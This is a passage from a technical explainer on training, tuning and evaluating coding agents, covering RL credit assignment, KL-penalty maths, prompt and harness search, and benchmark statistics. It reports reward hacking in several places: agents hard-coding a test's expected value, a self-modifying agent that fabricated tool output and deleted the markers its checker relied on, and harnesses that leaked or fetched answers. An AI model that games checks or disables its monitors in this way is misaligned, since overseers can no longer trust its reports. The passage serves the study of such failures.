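Zhang's survey covers 56 methods for assigning credit more precisely, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Some compare different actions taken from the same situation, or branch an attempt at an uncertain point and check how each continuation ends. *VICT* (2026) gives an action extra credit only if observable evidence links it to a particular check in the final test. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarises its attempt as it goes and cites the turns it identifies as critical. The method compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts and strengthens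 the advantages of those turns. The rubric that Yao and colleagues applied to unfinished attempts also cut the number of tokens used in training by 52.7%.

Scoring intermediate steps creates another proxy that an agent can game. Zhang describes the argument for a method called PURE, which is that a model credited with the sum of its step scores can add safe-looking steps that contribute nothing. PURE instead uses the lowest score among the remaining steps. More precise credit also can't correct a wrong final score. In the invoice example, a method that assigned credit perfectly would trace the exploit's passing score to the line that returns 42 and reinforce that line.

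### A penalty for moving away from the starting policy

Developers can limit how far training changes the policy overall by penalising its distance from the starting policy, *π*₀. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *π*(*y*) log( *π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*) ),

where *y* runs over all possible outputs, here complete attempts. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. If the starting policy chooses between two options with equal probability and the tuned one chooses the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

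The training objective is then to maximise

Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *π*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀),

where *β* sets the price of moving away. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain that the penalty helps preserve the original model's abilities, and that weakening it widens the gap between training on a proxy and training on the true reward.

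This objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add that constraint with a multiplier *λ*. At the maximum, a small change in any *π*(*y*) makes no difference, which means that for every output

*r*(*y*) − *β*( log( *π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*) ) + 1 ) + *λ* = 0.

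Solving for log *π*(*y*) gives

log *π*(*y*) = log *π*₀(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/*β* + *c*,

where the constant *c* is the same for all outputs. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

*π*\*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) e<sup>*r*(*y*)/*β*</sup> / *Z*.

The optimal policy *π*\* thus multiplies each output's original probability by e<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>, and *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### An easy task and a hard task

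Suppose *β* is 0.1 and any pass earns a reward of 1. Before rescaling, the probability of every passing attempt is multiplied by e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, and the probability of every failure stays the same. Before training, the agent succeeds honestly in 20% of attempts at an easy task and uses an exploit in 0.1%. On a hard task, it succeeds honestly in 0.1% of attempts and uses an exploit in 1%.

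| | Easy task, before | Easy task, after | Hard task, before | Hard task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest passes | 20% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Exploits | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 90.5% |
| Failures | 79.9% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 0.4% |

Honest work and the exploit earn the same reward, so the optimal policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the odds between them don't change. Those odds are 200 to 1 in favour of honest work on the easy task and 10 to 1 in favour of the exploit on the hard task. Training removes almost all the failures and scales up the agent's existing mix of passes, so most passes come from the exploit wherever honest success started out rarer. The pass rate ends above 99% on both tasks, so it can't be used to detect the gaming.

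A stronger penalty doesn't change the ratio of exploits to honest passes either, and it limits gaming here only by limiting learning as well. With *β* at 1, exploits on the hard task would end at 2.7% of attempts and honest passes at 0.27%.

When the rewards differ, the odds change, and small differences have large effects. The optimum multiplies the odds of honest work against the exploit by e<sup>(*r*<sub>honest</sub> − *r*<sub>exploit</sub>)/*β*</sup>. Suppose a metric with partial credit gives the exploit 1 and honest attempts on the easy task 0.75, because they miss a quarter of the requirements. If *β* is 0.1, the odds shift towards the exploit by a factor of about 12, and its final share of attempts would be nearly 6% instead of 0.5%.

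### Where real training departs from the calculation

The calculation describes one task in isolation and assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real algorithms fall short of it. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods on safety and summarisation tasks, PPO and GRPO both earned substantially less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence.

A network may also be unable to represent the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) demonstrates this with a model so small that every quantity can be computed exactly. The model writes sequences of three symbols, and nine of the 27 possible sequences pass a test. The test compares the first and third symbols, but the model chooses the third without access to the first. With *β* at 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on one passing sequence, whereas the optimal policy spreads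 it over all nine. Training did not preserve the odds between the passing sequences.

Many developers now leave out the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, but *K2-Horizon* reports using none, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* says recent large open systems "have converged on omitting this term". Dymetman shows that without the penalty, every policy that always passes scores equally well on the training objective. In the invoice example, an agent that always repairs the function and one that always returns 42 would both be optimal, and the course of training determines which one emerges.

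Training tends to favour whichever kind of pass is already more common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward by itself pushes a policy toward a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes this push. In the simplest case, where a policy has one adjustable number for each outcome, the policy gradient raises the number for each passing outcome in proportion to how often that outcome already occurs, so the more common kind of pass pulls further ahead. This would push the exploit's share above 90% on the hard task and favour honest success on the easy one.

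The calculation is also too optimistic about easy tasks because it assumes that training can make successful honest attempts more probable without encouraging unsuccessful ones. An agent often can't know in advance which of its repairs will work. At the opposite extreme, the agent can only choose between working honestly, which passes 20% of the time, and using an exploit that always passes, so the average rewards are 0.2 and 1. Under the same formula, with *β* at 0.1, the exploit's share of attempts rises from 0.1% to about 75%, even on the easy task. Real training lies between these extremes because practice also improves honest work.

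Tasks also share one set of weights, so what the model learns on one affects the others. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems that contained a loophole, with eight attempts per problem and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The proxy reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured with the loophole removed, peaked at 0.505, dropped to 0.19 after one pass through the training problems, and was 0 after two. In the isolated calculation, the probability of honest success can never fall, because the optimum multiplies it by at least as much as the probability of any other outcome. This experiment used single answers, not long attempts by agents, but it shows that reinforcing an exploit can displace an ability the model already had.

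### An exploit has to occur before training can reinforce it

The policy gradient changes probabilities based on attempts the agent has made. If no attempt contains a particular exploit, nothing reinforces it directly. An exploit with a 0.1% probability per attempt has a 0.8% chance of appearing in a group of eight attempts, and one with a 1% probability has a 7.7% chance. With 64 attempts, the chance for the 1% exploit rises to 47%.

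But a training run contains many groups. The Surge AI run described earlier collected 128 attempts 108 times, or 13,824 in all, so an exploit with a constant probability of 0.1% would turn up about 14 times. In practice the probability would rise, because each rewarded occurrence makes the next more likely.

Developers who want an agent to learn from hard tasks have a reason to let it attempt them more times. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), the agent made 16 attempts at each task it had always failed and five at each task it had always solved. Of 112 tasks it had failed in all four preliminary trials, 70 produced at least one success and one failure in the first round of training, which gave the algorithm something to learn from. Extra attempts make the agent more likely to find a rare honest success, but also more likely to find a rare exploit.

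*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied reward hacking in 325 training runs in which small models solved programming problems with known loopholes. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts used an exploit. Models that used exploits more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner. Among runs that started from the same policy, onset depended on the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems. It came sooner with more attempts per problem or when the easy problems came first.

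They also built a simulator that tracks the probability of honest success and of gaming on each problem, and lets the results on one problem change the probabilities on others. After they fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, it predicted the typical onset for a model with 4 billion weights to within about 11%. It had to predict a range of onsets for each set-up because runs with identical settings reached the halfway point at different steps. This variation arises because both the attempts and the resulting updates depend on chance.

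## How settings, prompts and agent software are chosen by score

Developers can choose a learning rate, the wording of a prompt or the code of a harness by trying several versions, scoring each one and keeping the best. A policy gradient can't make these choices because it adjusts only the weights, and developers who can't access a model's weights can't use one at all. Trying and scoring versions works on anything that can run and receive a score. Its main weakness is that the highest-scoring version often owes part of its score to luck.

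### Searching for good hyperparameters

In grid search, developers list a few values for each hyperparameter and train an agent with every combination. Three learning rates and three adapter sizes take nine runs, but five values for each of six hyperparameters take 15,625. In random search, they train agents with randomly drawn combinations. Nine runs then cover nine learning rates instead of three, which helps if the learning rate matters much more than the adapter size. The number of runs needn't grow with the number of hyperparameters. If 5% of all combinations are good enough, 60 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one.

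Unlike these two methods, Bayesian optimisation learns from earlier runs by fitting a statistical model to their results. The model predicts a score for each untried combination and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The next run then tests a combination that looks likely either to score well or to improve the model's predictions. *HARBOR* (2026) applies this method to harnesses, treating their optional features as hyperparameters.

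Population-based training tunes hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, while the weights are still changing. It trains several agents at once. At intervals, the software replaces the lowest-scoring agents with copies of the highest-scoring ones, then slightly alters the copies' hyperparameters. But if an agent raises its score through an exploit, copying its weights spreads the exploit to other agents.

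Developers also choose checkpoints by score. They run the saved versions on validation tasks and keep the best, or stop training once the validation score stops rising. If the validation metric is sound, this can recover a good version from a run that later went wrong. In the experiment by Deng, Huang and colleagues described earlier, choosing by true reward would have selected a checkpoint from before that reward collapsed, while choosing by the proxy reward would probably have selected one from after the model had learned the exploit.

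### Keeping the best of n outputs

Selection can also happen each time an agent does a task. In best-of-n sampling, the agent produces *n* outputs, a metric scores them, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. The weights stay the same, but the process takes *n* times as much computation. If an agent fixes a bug in 20% of its attempts and the tests are always accurate, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or 83%.

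With a faulty metric, the result can be much worse. On the hard task from the previous section, the agent succeeds honestly in 0.1% of attempts and uses an exploit in 1%. In 64 attempts, the chance of at least one pass is about 51%. If the software picks at random among the passes, it returns an exploit 46% of the time and an honest solution less than 5% of the time. An exploit is still 10 times as likely as an honest solution, as it was under the optimal policy with a KL penalty. Best-of-n also moves the agent's outputs away from the original policy, though the KL divergence grows only slowly with *n*.

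### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose developers test twenty configurations of an agent on 100 validation tasks, and each has a true success rate of 50%. Their scores will still differ by chance, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner appears to solve about 59% of tasks.

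If the developers then run the winner on 100 fresh tasks, its expected score is 50%. Its earlier lead came from luck on particular tasks, and there is no reason for that luck to recur. The new score still has a standard error of 5 points, but it isn't biased upward unless the developers use it to choose again. The earlier score can be biased even if the agent has memorised nothing. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, for prompts, that the bias comes from using the same data to choose a version and to measure it.

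The table gives the winner's average score when every configuration truly solves 50% of tasks:

| Configurations tried | 100 validation tasks | 400 validation tasks | 1,600 validation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.1% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 56.3% | 53.1% |

Halving the bias takes four times as many tasks. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) proves a similar square-root rule for the choice of prompts and shows that no better general rate is possible.

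These figures assume the configurations' errors are independent. In practice, the configurations attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones, which narrows the gaps between their scores. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's average excess falls from 9.3 points to 6.6.

When configurations really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to estimate how much. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of *s* and the measurement errors one of *e*, the real share of the winner's lead over the average is

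*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

If the standard deviation of the configurations' true scores (*s*) and that of the measurement noise are both 5 points, the best of twenty configurations appears 13.2 points above the average, and half of that lead is real. If *s* is only 1 point and the noise is unchanged, the top scorer still appears 9.5 points ahead, but less than half a point of that lead is real.

Picking the best prompts by score can also make it look as if a search discarded better prompts than it returned. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined 138 distinct prompts from 12 optimisation runs. The best archived prompts appeared to beat the ones the optimiser returned by 0.021, but the difference was −0.001 after the researchers corrected for having picked the best. One of their methods chooses the best prompt on half of the test data and measures it on the other half.

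### A language model that rewrites prompts

Developers often improve a prompt by reading failed attempts and revising the instructions. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates this by having a language model revise the prompt. It does not change model weights. It starts with a simple prompt and two sets of tasks, one for feedback and one for selecting prompts.

In each round, GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs the system on a few feedback tasks. It records what the model did, along with any text from the grader, such as a compiler error. A language model uses these records to identify what went wrong and write a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on that set. Unlike a score alone, a compiler error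 often shows why an attempt failed, which helps explain why GEPA can learn from few attempts.

GEPA chooses which prompt to revise by comparing scores on individual tasks, rather than by average score alone. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1 and 2, B solves only task 3, and C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C, because A solves both task 1 and task 2. It keeps B, which may contain a useful idea that A lacks, and picks A twice as often as B for the next revision. In a comparison on four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the prompt with the highest average raised it by 6.1.

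Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the training algorithm described in the previous section, on six benchmarks using the model Qwen3 8B. GEPA raised the average test score from 45.2% to 54.9%, and GRPO raised it to 48.9%. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GRPO scored higher on the AIME-2025 competition problems, 38% to 32%. The prompts GEPA produced for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0% to 62.0%.

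Another experiment reversed the metric so that GEPA searched for prompts that made a model fail. It found one that surrounded the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's success rate on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model wrote the answer placeholder instead of an actual answer. The same search can therefore make a model perform much worse if the metric is wrong.

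GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, but a developer watching a run sees the selection scores, which can be much too high. Hu and Tang ran GEPA on a newer model with only 16 validation questions. On a task of sorting questions into categories, the gain was 38.8 points on the validation questions and 19.2 on 600 held-out questions. On customer queries to a bank, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. When the search started from an already strong prompt, the validation gain was 25.0 points on both tasks, while the gains on held-out questions were 1.6 and 4.1. This fits the formula above, since a strong prompt leaves little real improvement to find.

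With 256 validation questions, the reported and real gains from the simple starting prompt differed by at most 3 points. But checking each prompt on more questions left less of the budget for trying new prompts, and GEPA's real gains didn't detectably increase. In separate experiments with a simpler loop, Hu and Tang corrected the reported gains with fewer evaluations by scoring the original and final prompts on 64 questions never used for selection. This removed the average bias, but the typical error was still 5.7 points. Their tasks had short answers, so the size of the effect may differ for agents that work over many steps.

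The version with the best selection score can be worse than the original. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) tested SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions for an agent. In one run, SkillOpt accepted one edit out of 20, which raised the selection score from 0.620 to 0.776, but the score on held-out questions fell by 3.22 points.

Prompt search can also involve gaming the score. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) warns that an optimiser can copy answers word for word into the prompt, and proposes a penalty for overlap between the prompt and the training questions. The penalty would have to allow for legitimate examples. For instance, one of GEPA's published prompts illustrates its advice with a search for the 2011 population of the Madeira archipelago. This looks like a detail from a training question, but it also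 makes the advice clearer.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The harness can affect the score as much as the prompt does. *Benchmarks as Software*, a study of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, found that switching from one harness to another with the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time per task closed the gap, so the slower harness was not necessarily less capable.

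In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent searches for better harnesses by editing its own code, while the underlying language model stays fixed. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical proposal for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores instead.

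The system starts with one agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines its own benchmark logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to create a new agent. The new agent attempts ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, up to 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the strongest agents attempt 200 tasks in total. The archive keeps every agent that still works, including ones that score lower than their parents, because a later change may build on them. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

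After 80 rounds, the score on the SWE-bench Verified tasks had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agent had added finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best (a form of best-of-n). On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 search tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored almost the same on both sets, so selection on a small number of tasks is a likely reason for the larger gain on the search tasks.

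However, much of the improvement was real. On Polyglot, whose tasks the search had never used, the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% and the original agent scored 14.2%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

They also found a clear case of an agent gaming its metric. Their agents sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without running the tool. To reduce this, they gave the system a new metric with a maximum of 2. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran, and a checker treated those markers in the model's own text as a sign of invented output. One agent scored 1.67 by improving how it detected and removed invented output. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers.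 It still invented output, but the checker could no longer recognise it.

The agent made this change even though its instructions said to leave the markers alone and the checking code was hidden from it. Gaming was more frequent when the checking code was visible. A rule that kept the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the one that disabled the check.

Researchers have since extended the search in several ways. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit both the code that does the tasks and the procedure that produces new agents. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants. *HarnessFlow* (2026) arranges complete harnesses in a tree and uses the results so far to select the branch for the next resource-intensive evaluation.

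*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent the code, scores and full records of every earlier harness and lets it decide what to read. On a text-classification problem, the median harness scored 50.0% on the search tasks when the agent had all three, but 34.6% when it had only the code and scores. The chosen harness scored 48.6% on separate test data, 7.7 points above the best hand-designed one.

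Lee and colleagues' result on Terminal-Bench 2 is harder to interpret, because they searched and reported scores on the same 89 tasks. Their harness solved 76.4% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for one of the harnesses the search started from. With so few tasks, choosing the highest-scoring harness could by itself produce a 1.7-point lead. They say that a separate test set would have weakened the search signal too much, and they checked the code for task-specific text.

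Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, kept test tasks hidden until each search had finished. In 115 of 162 runs, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score from the search. They note that this could reflect either selection or a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

### Where a better harness gets its score

A harness can score higher because it helps the model work better, because it uses more computing, or because it contains shortcuts that suit the benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separate these by building two extra versions. One gives the original harness as much computing as the new one. The other is the new harness with any shortcuts they can find removed. If *S* is the score on the search tasks, the total gain is the sum of

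- shortcuts: *S*(new) − *S*(new without shortcuts)
- extra computing: *S*(original with more computing) − *S*(original)
- the remainder: *S*(new without shortcuts) − *S*(original with more computing).

In 21 settings with statistically significant gains, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computing for 14%. The remainder is an upper limit on general improvement, since some shortcuts may have escaped detection. For two of the models tested with Meta-Harness on SWE-bench Verified, the method attributed none of the gain to shortcuts or extra computing, yet their new harnesses did worse than the originals on held-out tasks.

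Three optimisation systems found a shortcut in LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, and built it into their harnesses. In 21 of the 35 questions used in the search, one option was a statement that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved, and that statement was always the right answer. In ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks in a simulated home, some of the new harnesses solved every search task without calling the language model. Claude Opus 4.8 had written them as fixed programs with lists of where objects were likely to be.

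New tasks do not expose such shortcuts if they have the same flaw as the tasks used for tuning. On LiveMath's test set, one small model with its new harness correctly answered all 53 questions that contained the telltale option, but only 22 of the other 71. For similar reasons, choosing harnesses by validation score had mixed results, improving held-out performance in 10 of 16 settings and reducing it in 6.

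### Harnesses that gave the model the answers

*Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, a 2026 audit by the DebugML team, found harnesses that passed answers to the model. Harbor, an evaluation hub separate from the HARBOR tuning method, hosts 1,000 labelled records of attempts at Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. DebugML contributed most of these records. Of the 1,000, 469 are labelled as cheating by the harness and 373 as reward hacking by the agent during the task. The collection is meant for testing automated judges, so these numbers don't show how common cheating is.

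Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes several cases. In one, an agent called Pilot uploaded each task's test folder during its set-up. Its makers said this happened by accident when they adapted code from their own testing system. Another agent, OB-1, had encrypted solutions stored in its program. Terminal-Bench removed both from the leaderboard, and OB-1's makers apologised publicly.

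A third agent, ForgeCode, begins each task by writing a file of notes for itself. In several attempts it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file, and Terminal-Bench changed the scores for those attempts to zero. ForgeCode scored 81.8% and was the only agent using Claude Opus 4.6 that ranked above Meta-Harness. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from ForgeCode's public code, and it is unclear how much of the score depended on downloaded solutions.

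According to the audit, some developers may not have put the answers there deliberately, because the coding agents used to build the harnesses may have introduced the leak. Experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues make this plausible, since in both a coding agent wrote code that raised the score without doing the intended work. Pilot's case also fits this explanation, since a person or a coding agent could copy a test folder by mistake. Encrypted solutions are much harder to explain as an accident, and ForgeCode's agent fetched its answers while doing the tasks, not while anyone was building the harness. Terminal-Bench's account does not establish that a coding agent wrote the leaking code in any of these cases.

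## How testing checks a tuned agent, and how reused tests mislead

After choosing a version of an agent, developers run it on test tasks held out from training and selection. The share it solves is an estimate of its success rate on the wider pool of tasks the test represents, such as bug reports from similar projects. If the test tasks are a random sample from that pool, the estimate is right on average, and developers can calculate how far off it is likely to be.

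### How precise a score is

Suppose an agent solves 350 of 500 held-out tasks, or 70%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a score and the true rate, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it is 70% ± 4 points, or 66% to 74%. If developers repeated the test many times with new random tasks and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. An interval half as wide takes four times as many tasks, so ±2 points needs about 2,000 tasks and ±1 point about 8,000.

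*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out these methods for language models and notes that few question-and-answer benchmarks reported error bars at the time.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks can be more precise than the separate intervals suggest. If a second agent scores 73% on a different set of 500 tasks, the 3-point difference has a margin of ±5.6 points and could easily be chance. The two agents might instead attempt the same 500 tasks and get the same result on all but 35, of which the second agent solves 25 and the first solves 10. The difference is still 3 points, but the margin is only ±2.3 because the tasks on which they agree add no noise.

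### Variation between runs and between set-ups

An agent's choices are partly random, so it can get different scores on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two harnesses. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run through the benchmark they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always choose its most probable next token. They warn that a reported improvement of 2–3 points may be noise. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), it takes about nine runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point.

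Extra runs reduce only part of the error. In the 70% example, the standard error of 2.05 points reflects both the choice of tasks and chance differences between attempts. If scores on the same tasks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, the choice of tasks contributes √(2.05² − 1.5²), or about 1.4 points. Running every task many times would therefore narrow the interval from ±4 to about ±2.7 points, and narrowing it further would require more tasks.

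Counting repeated attempts as new tasks is also a mistake. Ten runs of 500 tasks give 5,000 results. If the agent always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, the last 4,500 results would add no information, and the correct standard error would be √10 (about 3.2) times the one calculated by treating all 5,000 results as independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites a finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times those that researchers typically report.

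Repeated runs can show how consistent an agent is. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Two agents could both score 70%, one by always solving the same 70% of tasks and the other by having a 70% chance on every task. The first agent's pass@3 and pass^3 would both be 70%, while the second's would be 97% and 34%. That low pass^3 would matter a great deal to someone who can't check the agent's work.

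The test set-up is a separate source of error. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. The harness also affects scores, as the Terminal-Bench comparison in the previous section showed. Adding tasks or runs can't remove these differences, because the set-up affects every attempt in the same direction.

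Even the list of tasks can vary. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If an agent solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%. Epoch AI uses 484 of the problems in its own tests. It also substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores for the same model from before and after the upgrade might not be comparable.

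### How repeated use leaks the test set

Confidence intervals assume that the agent doesn't depend on the test tasks. Picking the agent with the highest of many scores breaks this assumption. The resulting bias can grow much faster when developers also use each score to decide what to try next, because each score gives them some information about the test set.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this with an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, and contestants see only their overall scores. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. Each list scores close to 50%, and about half score slightly above it by luck. The contestant keeps those lists and takes a majority vote among them on every question. By calculation, the combined list would score about 61% on the 4,000 hidden answers but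 only 50% on any new ones, because the contestant has learned nothing about the subject.

In general, this attack inflates the score roughly in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test items. If the contestant had fixed all the submissions before seeing any scores, the largest error would grow roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the inflation from the attack by 10, but multiplies the largest error from fixed submissions by only 1.7.

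The same thing can happen without an attack. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables. All the data were random, so no method could truly do better than 50%. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the answer in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set but about 50% on fresh data, because the analyst had used the holdout set both to choose the variables and to measure the result.

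### Two ways to limit the leak

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout set, which developers can consult only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each new version, the algorithm compares the version's average scores on the training and holdout sets. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise added. Otherwise, it returns the training score.

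With a threshold of about 4 points, the algorithm would return 75% for a version that scores 75% in training and 73% on the holdout set. The developers would learn only that the holdout score is near 75%. For a version that scores 85% in training and 72% on the holdout set, the algorithm would return a figure near 72%, which reveals the overfitting. Each answer that reveals overfitting uses up part of a fixed budget, and the algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out.

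The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. Here it limits how much any single test item can influence an answer, which makes it hard to fit a model to particular items. In the simulation with random data, Thresholdout estimated the classifier's accuracy to within the 4-point threshold. When the researchers made 20 variables informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

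The method is hard to apply to agents because their test sets are small. Taken literally, the theorem behind it would require about 1.4 million holdout items to keep 100 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of only one case of overfitting. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used much looser settings in their simulation. But the simulation still had 10,000 holdout examples, 20 times the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

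Blum and Hardt's simpler remedy, the Ladder mechanism, shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 70%, the leaderboard still shows 70% after a submission that scores 70.6%. A submission that scores 71.4% is shown as 71%, because the mechanism also rounds scores. A contestant therefore can't tell which of two poor submissions was slightly better, and the majority-vote attack depends on that information.

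The margin also limits how often the score can change. A 1-point margin allows at most about 100 improvements, however many submissions a contestant makes. Blum and Hardt prove that if the organisers choose a suitable margin, the error grows at most in proportion to (log *k* / *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, apart from a small correction. A second version sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

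They also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a competition to predict the quality of photographs. The ranking hardly changed, partly because the contestants had not overfitted much. The Ladder's main drawback is that it hides real improvements when they are small, as they often are when developers tune agents.

### New images for an old benchmark

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether reuse had made old benchmarks unreliable. They studied ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare models for almost ten years. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions.

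Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11–14 points on ImageNet and by 3–15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for 10,000 images is at most ±1 point.

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. The first is the ordinary sampling error of the new test. The second, the adaptivity gap, is the amount by which reuse had inflated the old scores. The third, the distribution gap, arises if the new images differ systematically from the old ones despite the researchers' efforts to match them.

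Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 to about 1.7. This suggests that reuse was not the main cause of the lower scores on the new images. Researchers had developed the later models after many more rounds of feedback from the same test, so reuse should have made those models' gains shrink on the new images. The order of the models also stayed nearly the same, although the top ImageNet model fell to third and the fourth-placed one came first.

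Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. So years of reuse had not spoiled the rankings, but the scores depended heavily on small details of how people had selected the images.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested why reuse often does little harm. Researchers who use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder mechanism. This is less reassuring for agents, because many agent benchmarks have a few hundred tasks or fewer, while ImageNet has tens of thousands of test images. An automated search can also respond to far more scores, in far more detail, than a researcher would.

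### Test items in the training data

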